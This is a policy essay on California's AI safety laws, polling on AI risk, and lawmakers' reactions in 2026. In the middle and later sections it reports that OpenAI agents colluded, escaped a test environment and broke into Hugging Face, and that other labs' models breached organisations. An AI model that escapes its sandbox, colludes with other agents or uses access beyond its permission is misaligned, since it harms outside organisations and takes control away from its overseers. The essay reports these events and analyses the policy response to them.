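Opponents objected that the bill's supporters lacked evidence of these harms. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024), wrote to Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation. She also argued that researchers had not yet developed standard tests for dangerous abilities, so companies could not be confident they were complying. Roll Call (2024) reports that a group of California Democrats in Congress made similar objections a week later. In a letter published by NetChoice (2024), an industry coalition called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties.

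In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered that the bill was not about the kind of danger shown in *The Terminator*. He cited reports that models were getting close to being useful for making biological weapons, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had named this as a possible danger of their own models. He wrote that lawmakers would never pass any law if they waited for safety standards to become completely clear.

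The absence of past attacks was weak evidence against the bill, because the bill concerned models far more powerful than the ones people had been using. But Wiener's evidence for it was also limited. He quoted an expert who had tested a model and said such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. This suggests that the danger was growing, but it doesn't show how close anyone was to making a weapon. The Assembly committee thought that GPT-4, then among the most advanced models, probably could not cause a critical harm.

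The opponents also relied on a prediction. Lofgren warned that companies might leave California or stop releasing models there, and called this "not entirely speculative" because Meta had withheld some models from Europe. Wiener replied that similar predictions about California's privacy law had proved false, and that moving away wouldn't help a company that still did business in the state. There was a precedent for withholding models but not for an AI-made plague, though a plague could cause much greater losses. Neither letter estimated the probability or size of either harm.

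The California Chamber of Commerce objected more specifically to an earlier draft's exemption for models without dangerous abilities. Developers had to claim the exemption before training, when they had no model to test. The committee agreed that this made no sense and removed the exemption. It still thought the state should act early, and quoted a think tank's warning that AI was advancing faster than governments make policy. The bill would also have helped with the lack of evidence by requiring companies to test their models for the abilities in dispute.

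### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his message, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, but wrote that a California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He wanted the law to be based on an analysis of how AI's abilities were developing. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

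Newsom also objected to regulating models by their size. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people a "false sense of security", while a large model would face strict rules even when people used it for basic tasks. These criticisms are consistent, because training cost is a crude measure that can overstate or understate a model's danger. But the possibility that small models are dangerous is a reason to regulate more models rather than to leave the largest ones unregulated.

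Some observers thought the industry had persuaded Newsom to veto the bill. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes an intense lobbying campaign against the bill, which would have set a de facto national standard. Newsom begins the argument in his veto message by noting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He may have been sincere about the evidence and also worried about losing those companies.

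### How SB 53 differed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to study how California should regulate the most advanced models. They published their report in June 2025. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) describes Wiener's new bill as responsive to the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

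SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and protects employees who report dangers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it a "light-touch approach" because it lets companies choose their own safety standards. It drops the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down and the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. The committee wanted outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

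The law's full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to 50 or more people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

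A press release from the California State Senate quoted the expert group on the evidence that AI models add to the risk of chemical and biological weapons. Newsom therefore had a fuller scientific case than in 2024, but the catastrophes were still hypothetical. SB 53 also kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it too leaves out small, dangerous models. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests that this objection was not decisive in 2024 and that SB 53's lighter duties mattered more.

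Companies still fought the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened it after the technology industry lobbied them. According to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, some of the largest companies then spent millions on a late campaign to stop the bill, though Anthropic supported it.

### SB 243 and the deaths of two teenagers

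Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made it. She also held a press conference with Steve Padilla, a Democratic California state senator, and testified for his bill, SB 243, at several hearings, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. In August 2025, Padilla learned of the death of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents blamed ChatGPT, and wrote to every state legislator about the need for safeguards.

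SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

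Padilla used Setzer's death as his main example of the danger. When Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, he spoke of "truly horrific and tragic examples of young people harmed by unregulated tech", according to TechInformed. Garcia said a chatbot would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide. This overstates the law, because a company can comply by following a reasonable protocol that sometimes fails.

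Despite the deaths, the Assembly significantly narrowed the bill, exempted some products and removed a requirement for outside audits. SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025) reports that some child protection groups and some of the industry opposed the bill.

### Whether known victims made the difference

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
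| Harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Death or serious injury to 50 or more people, or over $1 billion of damage | Suicide, self-harm and sexual content for minors |
| Known victims | No | No | Yes |
| Main duty | Test models and withhold dangerous ones | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Keep a crisis protocol and warn minors |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No |
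| Result | Vetoed | Signed after 265 days | Signed after 256 days |

The chatbot bill, SB 243, became law at its first attempt, while Wiener needed two attempts and almost 20 months to get a weaker law on catastrophes, SB 53. The times from introduction to law are a poor guide to urgency, since most California bills start early in the year and reach the governor in September. SB 243 was only slightly faster than SB 53 by that measure. CoinGeek dates the introduction of SB 53 to 7 January 2025, and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 243* dates that of SB 243 to 30 January.

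The legislature had been willing to act on catastrophic harm from the start. Only one senator opposed SB 1047 in its first Senate vote, while SB 243 passed its first Senate vote by 28 to 5. In September 2025, after news of Raine's death, the Senate approved the final version of SB 243 by 33 to 3. The death may have increased support, but so may the amendments that narrowed the bill.

Newsom's other decisions are stronger evidence against the idea that known victims determine whether he signs a bill. He vetoed a stricter bill hours after signing SB 243, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. The vetoed bill would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. Both bills reached him in the same weeks, after the same children had died. For harms with known victims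 and for harms not yet seen, he signed a bill that placed light duties on companies and vetoed one that placed heavy duties on them. The burden on companies therefore predicts these four decisions better than the presence of victims does.

Legal clarity is a less convincing explanation. It's easier to say whether a chatbot gave a suicidal user a hotline number than whether a model poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued that SB 243 regulated speech and didn't make clear what counted as a sufficient protocol. Courts had also already blocked two California laws meant to protect children online.

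Lobbying probably affected all these bills, but lobbying alone can't explain why some passed. The industry opposed SB 53 and SB 243, but Newsom signed both. Lobbyists seem to have been better at removing expensive requirements than at stopping bills.

The best evidence that victims matter is SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 and which lawmakers named Adam's Law. Raine's mother, Maria, brought a photograph of her son to the signing event, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law replaces SB 243's rules for minors with much stricter ones. Operators must assess the risks to children before they release a chatbot, and by default must limit a child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.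 They must also pay for independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. Lawmakers had dropped audits from both 2025 laws, and they restored them first for chatbot harms to children, which had known victims.

Even here, both the victims and the industry had influence. OpenAI, which Raine's parents had sued, publicly supported Adam's Law. Lawsuits and bad publicity may make companies more willing to accept regulation. If so, the deaths changed the law partly by changing the industry's position.

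Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, after one of its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and that Wiener called this gap a mistake. The July 2025 draft would have required companies to report a loss of control that damaged property, but the final law requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so a visible incident can apparently change a company's position even without a human victim.

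### Europe and Illinois

The European Union also moved faster on a harm with identifiable victims. In 2026 it amended its AI Act to ban AI-made intimate imagery, but delayed its requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to choose among job applicants. Such software can harm people too, but unlike someone who finds a fake nude picture of herself, a rejected applicant rarely learns that an AI system was responsible.

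The European case fits the idea that lawmakers act faster when a harm has known victims, but the difference in cost to industry would explain the same result. Most companies lose nothing from a ban on fake nude pictures, while the high-risk duties affect employers, banks and software makers across the continent. A ban is also simpler to write than rules on how to test and document a complex system.

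Illinois is a clearer exception because it passed an audit law in 2026 to address severe AI harms that have not occurred. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the law with those in California and New York, and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Lawmakers will evidently regulate catastrophic risks, and even require audits, before anyone has been harmed. Illinois may have found this easier because fewer leading AI companies are based there.

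### What voters reward

Politicians may gain less from preventing a disaster than from helping people after one. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared federal spending on natural disasters with presidential election results by county from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but had no detectable gain where the government had spent more on preparing for disasters.

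Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of later damage. On that estimate, $10 million of preparedness spending would prevent about $150 million of damage but earn the president no votes. A president who wanted to be re-elected would spend too little on preparedness, even knowing that it worked.

Voters may still care about prevention despite these results. The government spent much less on preparedness than on relief, so a small gain in votes from preparedness spending would have been hard to detect. Relief also often reaches people as money, and they may be grateful for the payment rather than judging the policy. The government did not allocate either kind of spending at random, so the effect on votes and the $15 figure are both less certain.

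Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller, in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), found that relief after Germany's 2002 floods raised the governing party's vote by about seven percentage points in the affected areas. About a quarter of that gain remained three years later, so voters were less forgetful than the word "myopic" suggests. In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), Sean Gailmard and John Patty used a mathematical model to show that even rational voters may fail to reward prevention. Voters can see that a flooded town needs help, but they can't easily tell whether a politician who spends on prevention is protecting them or serving a private interest.

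The same uncertainty applies to AI, because no one will know if SB 53 prevents an attack. Voters therefore can't easily tell whether the law was a sensible precaution or an unnecessary burden. When Newsom signed Adam's Law, voters could see whom he was trying to protect. But neither chatbot law paid anyone, and both were meant to prevent future deaths, so they were not disaster relief in Healy and Malhotra's sense. Newsom also signed SB 53, which had no known victim. A politician can claim credit for a law when signing it, long before anyone knows whether it has prevented anything.

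## The rogue-agent incidents of 2026 and public opinion

When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, people knew about loss of control over AI only from arguments, laboratory tests and fiction. Less than ten months later, AI systems broke into a real company without their developer's knowledge. If real events change how people judge a danger they had only heard about, opinion about AI should have shifted in the summer of 2026. Several pollsters had asked the same questions earlier, so we can check whether it did.

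### What happened

According to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian news report about a poll on AI, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) joined forces during a test, left their restricted environment and attacked the website of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026. The Straits Times reports that neither company knew of this at first. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly set-up tests. Meta and Google later disclosed breaches by their own models.

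The known victims were organisations whose staff had to find and repair the damage. Hardly anyone else lost money or a service they relied on. Most people heard about the break-ins from journalists, who had heard about them from the companies, and there were no wrecked buildings or injured people to photograph. An engineer at Hugging Face had experienced an AI system out of control, but nearly everyone else still knew of the danger only from descriptions, although these now described something that had happened.

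### What theory would predict

A focusing event draws public and official attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By his definition, the event must be sudden and fairly rare, and must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. The harm must fall, or threaten to fall, on a particular place or community, and the public and officials must learn of the event at nearly the same time.

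Birkland's theory mainly predicts that an event will draw attention to a problem. Newspapers cover the problem more, legislators hold more hearings, and groups that already wanted a new policy use the event to argue for it. How much of this happens depends on whether such groups exist. For example, scientists and engineers were ready to press for better preparation after an earthquake, but fewer organised advocates were ready to do so after a hurricane. The theory can hold even if the average person thinks the danger is no likelier than before.

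The July break-in fits most of the definition. It was sudden, unusual and a plausible sign of worse to come, and advocates of AI regulation were already organised. The harm fits less well, because it fell on companies that host software, a small community that few voters belong to.

Some political analysts had expected a crisis to change opinion. In a conversation published by The Argument before the break-ins, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter more to the public. His colleague Lakshya Jain gave the example of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls showed beforehand that ending it would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. Unlike the attack on Hugging Face, which changed almost nobody's life, the end of *Roe* immediately changed what many women could legally do.

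The other theory is that scientists, reporters, campaigners and officials can each make a hazard seem more or less alarming as they pass on information about it. Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed this in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). The public's reaction can then lead to new rules or distrust of a whole industry, as it did after Three Mile Island. In a 1992 study of 128 hazard events, Renn and colleagues found that people's perceptions and responses were more closely related to exposure to the risk than to the size of the harm. This suggests that a break-in that hurt nobody could still alarm people if they thought the same systems might affect them.

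Social amplification theory is hard to test because it can explain any public reaction, whether alarm (someone amplified the risk) or calm (someone played it down). It yields a prediction only if researchers know in advance whom people listen to. In 2026, some AI researchers and company heads warned about the risks of AI, while President Trump dismissed their warnings. The theory would therefore predict more alarm among his opponents than among his supporters, and perhaps little change in the national average.

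### The same questions before and after

Quinnipiac University and Reuters/Ipsos both asked questions about AI more than once in 2026. Gallup (2026) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* both report series that go back to 2023. The table lists the main comparisons, including some changes that look like reactions to the break-in but are not.

| Answer | Earlier | Later | Did the July break-in come between them? |
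|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | No |
| The same answer (Quinnipiac University) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Yes |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (The Straits Times, on Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | No, both polls came after it |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Probably not |
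| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) | Yes, but so did three years of other news |
| Conservatives concerned about the same (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) | Yes, with the same problem |

Quinnipiac's polls allow the cleanest comparison. The share of respondents expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points in the year before the break-in and then hardly changed. If each poll questioned about 1,000 people, chance alone could shift the result by about four points in either direction. The summer's events could therefore have had a small effect that these polls missed, but almost certainly not one as large as the earlier 11-point rise.

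In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026, 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, about the same share as in August 2025. Between the two polls, AI systems got out of control in several companies' tests.

The rise from 36% to 39% in the other Reuters/Ipsos question is weak evidence that opinion changed. The margin of error is three points for the September figure and about four for the difference between two such polls. The August poll also can't serve as a baseline for the break-in, which had been in the news since July. At most, the change could reflect later news, such as the calls from AI companies for a slowdown. According to The Straits Times, 69% of Americans said they had followed that news.

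A poll's publication date can also be misleading, because the interviews may have taken place weeks earlier. Semafor had reported Gallup's 39% by late July, so Gallup probably did its interviews before most people could have heard that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Pew Research Center (2026) published a report on young adults' growing wariness of AI on 18 August, but it had questioned them from 22 to 28 June. Opinion also changes without any break-in. In Gallup's polls, the share seeing more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025 and then rose again.

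YouGov's polls are the best evidence that fear of extinction from AI has grown. In April 2023, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov asked again that November, 43% were. Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned at the time, but by September 2026 they were 17 points apart, entirely because liberals had become more worried.

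Social amplification would predict a split like this, since conservatives are more likely to trust Trump. But in those three years, liberals may have begun to worry well before the summer, for instance as they came to associate AI companies with a president they opposed. Later in September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Its headline and that of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of public warnings, both suggest a recent change. If concern did rise in September, the warnings are a more likely cause than a break-in two months earlier.

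Polls on the pace of AI are harder to compare because different pollsters conducted them, and whether concern appears to rise or fall depends on which two are compared. In January 2026, 59% of respondents to a Fox News poll thought AI was moving too quickly, as reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. An AP-NORC poll found 64% in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

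The gap between the parties may be more informative, since it compares people who answered the same poll. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In October, about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought so. Republicans may have become less worried about the pace just as company heads began to call for a slowdown and Trump rejected it. However, the two polls used different methods, which could explain part of the change.

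### Why the averages moved so little

Before the summer, many Americans already expected AI to do harm. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, and 16% mostly or entirely positive. People who already thought AI could escape human control learned less from seeing it happen than people who had thought it impossible, and a poll may not show what the first group did learn.

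Suppose, with invented figures, that a break-in like July's is five times as likely if companies can't reliably control their agents as if they can. Someone who had put the chance that they can't at 60% should then raise it to about 88%, and someone who had put it at 10% should raise it to about 36%. A poll asking whether companies have probably lost control of their agents would miss both changes, because the first person would answer yes before and after the break-in and the second would answer no both times. A question with more answer options would show some of this change, which is a reason to track the share of people who are "very" concerned as well as the total who are concerned.

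The lack of personal harm probably mattered too. Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time either, but people living nearby could see the reactor and had good reason to consider leaving. People who read about the Hugging Face incident had no action to take, and the chatbots on their phones worked as well as before. Weber's account of climate change would predict a weak reaction to such news.

The public also had more than one event to react to. Several companies disclosed breaches, then a researcher resigned, company heads issued warnings and the president dismissed those warnings, all during an election campaign. Some of this news was alarming and some reassuring, so the effects could have cancelled out. National polls taken weeks apart can't separate them. A survey already under way on the day OpenAI identified its agents would do better, because researchers could compare people interviewed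 just before with people interviewed just after. Questioning the same people both times would be better still.

People can also start to care more about AI without changing their opinion of it. Political scientists call the attention people give an issue its salience, and a focusing event is supposed to change it. Someone who had always thought AI dangerous might begin writing to Congress about it in August, but would still give the same answer to a poll that asked only whether AI was dangerous.

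By the autumn, the public supported strict policies. Quinnipiac University found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it bad. The Politico poll reported by Kommersant found less support for a pause, with 48% for it and 31% against.

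It is unclear whether the incidents produced these majorities, because the pollsters had not asked the same questions before July. Most Americans already thought in January and May that AI was moving too fast, so demand for regulation may have been about as high in the spring, when fewer pollsters were asking about it. The clearer change was among politicians, who began to talk about these risks much more.

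### Fear of people and fear of machines

AI agents acted on their own in July 2026, but in Quinnipiac's September poll Americans still worried more about humans misusing AI (52%) than about autonomous agents (33%).

This could be a sensible judgement. People have long experience of fraud, war and terrorism and can easily imagine AI being used in them. Misuse also doesn't require AI to have any tendency to act against its developers' wishes. But people may simply find a criminal easier to picture than a program with an unintended goal. If so, the answer reflects availability and is poor evidence about which danger is greater. Distrust of AI companies may also matter. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and some of these respondents may have blamed the companies for July's events and therefore counted the events as harm done by humans.

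Thirty-three percent of Americans worry more about autonomous agents than about human malice. That is a large share, and it might have been much smaller a year earlier. Without a version of the question from before July, nobody can tell whether the break-ins raised it. But the incidents did not make rogue agents the form of AI harm that Americans fear most.

### Data centres and the November elections

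Unlike an escaped agent, data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other software, can be seen and heard. The Straits Times mentions that their noise angers neighbours, and EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago, describes higher utility costs and worries about reliable power in rural areas where companies build them. In a poll that RealClearPolling described in February 2026, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses.

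In Birkland's terms, a data centre is almost the reverse of the July break-in. It harms a definite community, but there is no sudden event, because it takes months or years to build and its effects last as long as it runs. People also have an obvious way to oppose a data centre, by asking a local council to refuse permission, but they have no equivalent for rogue agents. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that he could picture driverless trucks taking his job, and he also mentioned the killer robots of *Terminator*. He said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

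However, opposition to data centres rests only partly on experience. In November, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters, nationally and in every closely contested Senate race, opposed having one built in their community. Most of those voters can't already live beside one. Many were judging a future nuisance from news reports and other people's complaints, as they do with other AI risks. With data centres, though, they might know somebody who has heard the noise or paid the bill.

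Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the fear of extinction and the opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels of opposition" to AI. This seems to describe people's reasons correctly, since someone can object to a noisy data centre while thinking the fear of extinction is absurd. But the two may not be independent, because a general dislike of AI could contribute to both, as the affect heuristic would predict. For example, a candidate who promises to block a data centre might win support from people who mainly worry about their jobs.

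Over half of voters in the CBS exit polls called data centres a major factor in their vote, but voters could name several major factors. About nine in ten said the same of the cost of living, and the economy was the top issue (CBS News, 2026). Some voters may also have been thinking of their electricity bills when they answered both questions.

Most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, and CBS concluded that the opposition had benefited Democratic candidates. The evidence is weak, because Democrats were already more negative about AI and many of these voters would have backed the party anyway. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. To show that the issue changed votes, researchers would need to find people who switched party or turned out because of it.

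A second exit poll, by Hart Research, found a larger advantage for Democrats, with voters in battleground areas favouring them over Republicans on AI data centres by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result, released the poll. In October, the AP-NORC poll had found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. The Democrats may have gained an advantage during the campaign, or voters may judge the parties differently on data centres than on AI in general. Voters who preferred the Democrats on data centres could still have chosen them because of grocery prices, and these results do not show whether fear of losing control of AI changed anyone's vote.

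## Congress and Parliament in September 2026: a resignation letter and its effect

Americans' answers to polls hardly changed after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Politicians changed much more, mostly in September. Within about ten days, senators of both parties called AI a possible catastrophe, and dozens of British lawmakers asked their prime minister to ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at most mental work). Much of the change in Washington followed a little-known researcher's public resignation.

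### The events of September

| Date | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence | |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces that he has resigned from Anthropic | Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduces a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 9 September | Members of both parties call for new laws and inquiries | |
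| 11 September | | More than 70 MPs and peers ask the prime minister to support Sobel's bill |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill | |
| 29 September | Senate talks on a bipartisan bill have stalled; President Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | |

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligent AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. His bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives the July break-in as a reason for the bill and quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another, including "We should obey collective".

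The ban might cover some existing systems. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria in the bill, including whether the AI can get into secured systems without permission, as OpenAI's agents had already done.

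Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. He wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to the translation in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken the danger to heart, while people at Anthropic understood it but raced anyway because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. He also thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace.

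Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes the response in Congress the next day. Democrat Ro Khanna called for a regulator like those for nuclear energy and aircraft, and Republican Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session on AI. Republican Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff." He hoped for progress on a bill by Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would require developers to work with government experts to test models for nuclear and biological dangers.

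In Britain, Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under a procedure that lets an ordinary MP make a short case for a new law. Coxon's posts appeared later, after midnight London time, so the bill can't have been a response to them. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the letter's signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Roughly one in twenty of Parliament's approximately 1,400 members had signed. They asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach.

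### Why the letter had more effect than the break-in

Lawmakers could already have learned most of what Coxon told them. Cruz said the posts reminded him of an interview he had done the year before, in which Elon Musk put the odds of AI destroying humanity at 10–20%. The letter seems to have worked through availability, by bringing that estimate back to mind, and to have given him an occasion to talk about it.

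A letter from one person is also easier to grasp than a technical report about a thousand software agents. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted by Hindustan Times, said most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. That may be true, although Jack Clark of Anthropic had answered House members' questions about loss of control in 2025. Unlike Clark, Coxon no longer worked for a company whose products he might be promoting. He had also left before his Anthropic shares vested, although he kept shares in OpenAI, according to the partisan site RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026).

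Giving up money is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but weaker evidence that he was right. Suppose the danger is small, but each of an industry's 2,000 researchers has a 1-in-500 chance each year of becoming alarmed enough to resign in public. The chance of at least one such resignation in a given year is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%, so a single resignation would be almost no evidence that the danger is large.

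The reaction of colleagues who stayed was more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what its developers intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also said that current models pose a relatively low risk. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority. Both men volunteered their views, which may not be typical even of Anthropic's staff.

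Before Coxon, several researchers had left OpenAI and other companies over similar fears, as the Greek site Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* notes. One safety researcher had left Anthropic earlier in 2026 to write poetry, warning that the world was in danger. None of these departures drew a comparable reaction in Congress, so an insider's warning was probably not enough by itself. The newsletter Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that Coxon's message got attention because it followed weeks of news about the July attack. Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House, linked the two when she said, "Safety researchers are resigning, powerful AI models are breaking out of their labs."

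The timing may also have mattered. Coxon posted the day after Labor Day, when members of Congress were returning from their usual August away from Washington. The midterm elections were eight weeks away. Democrats hoped to win the House, and two of them had met their leader the week before to discuss a committee on AI. On 3 September OpenAI had released a new model, Astra, that its president said might count as artificial general intelligence. Because these events came so close together, nobody can say how much the letter would have achieved in a quieter month.

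Advocates also had proposals ready, which probably helped, as Birkland's theory would predict. Sanders had announced his ban, and Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, answered Coxon's posts by calling for a vote on an existing bill that would require a way to shut AI systems down. Even the inquiries that Hawley and his Democratic colleague Richard Blumenthal announced on 9 September were about the July attack. The letter probably drew attention to work that was already under way, roughly as *WarGames* did for computer security.

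### The sceptics' case

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, objected that Coxon had disclosed nothing. According to *Follow the Power*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, which sides with Sacks, Coxon produced no hidden document or incident, and when WIRED magazine asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he replied, "No, not yet." This is a fair criticism of anyone who treated the letter as a leak, but Coxon was making a forecast. He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

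Sacks, Cruz and others also suspected a coordinated campaign. The Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three people from groups that work on AI policy or forecasts shared the post within 15 minutes. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, linked organisations that issue such warnings to allies of Anthropic.

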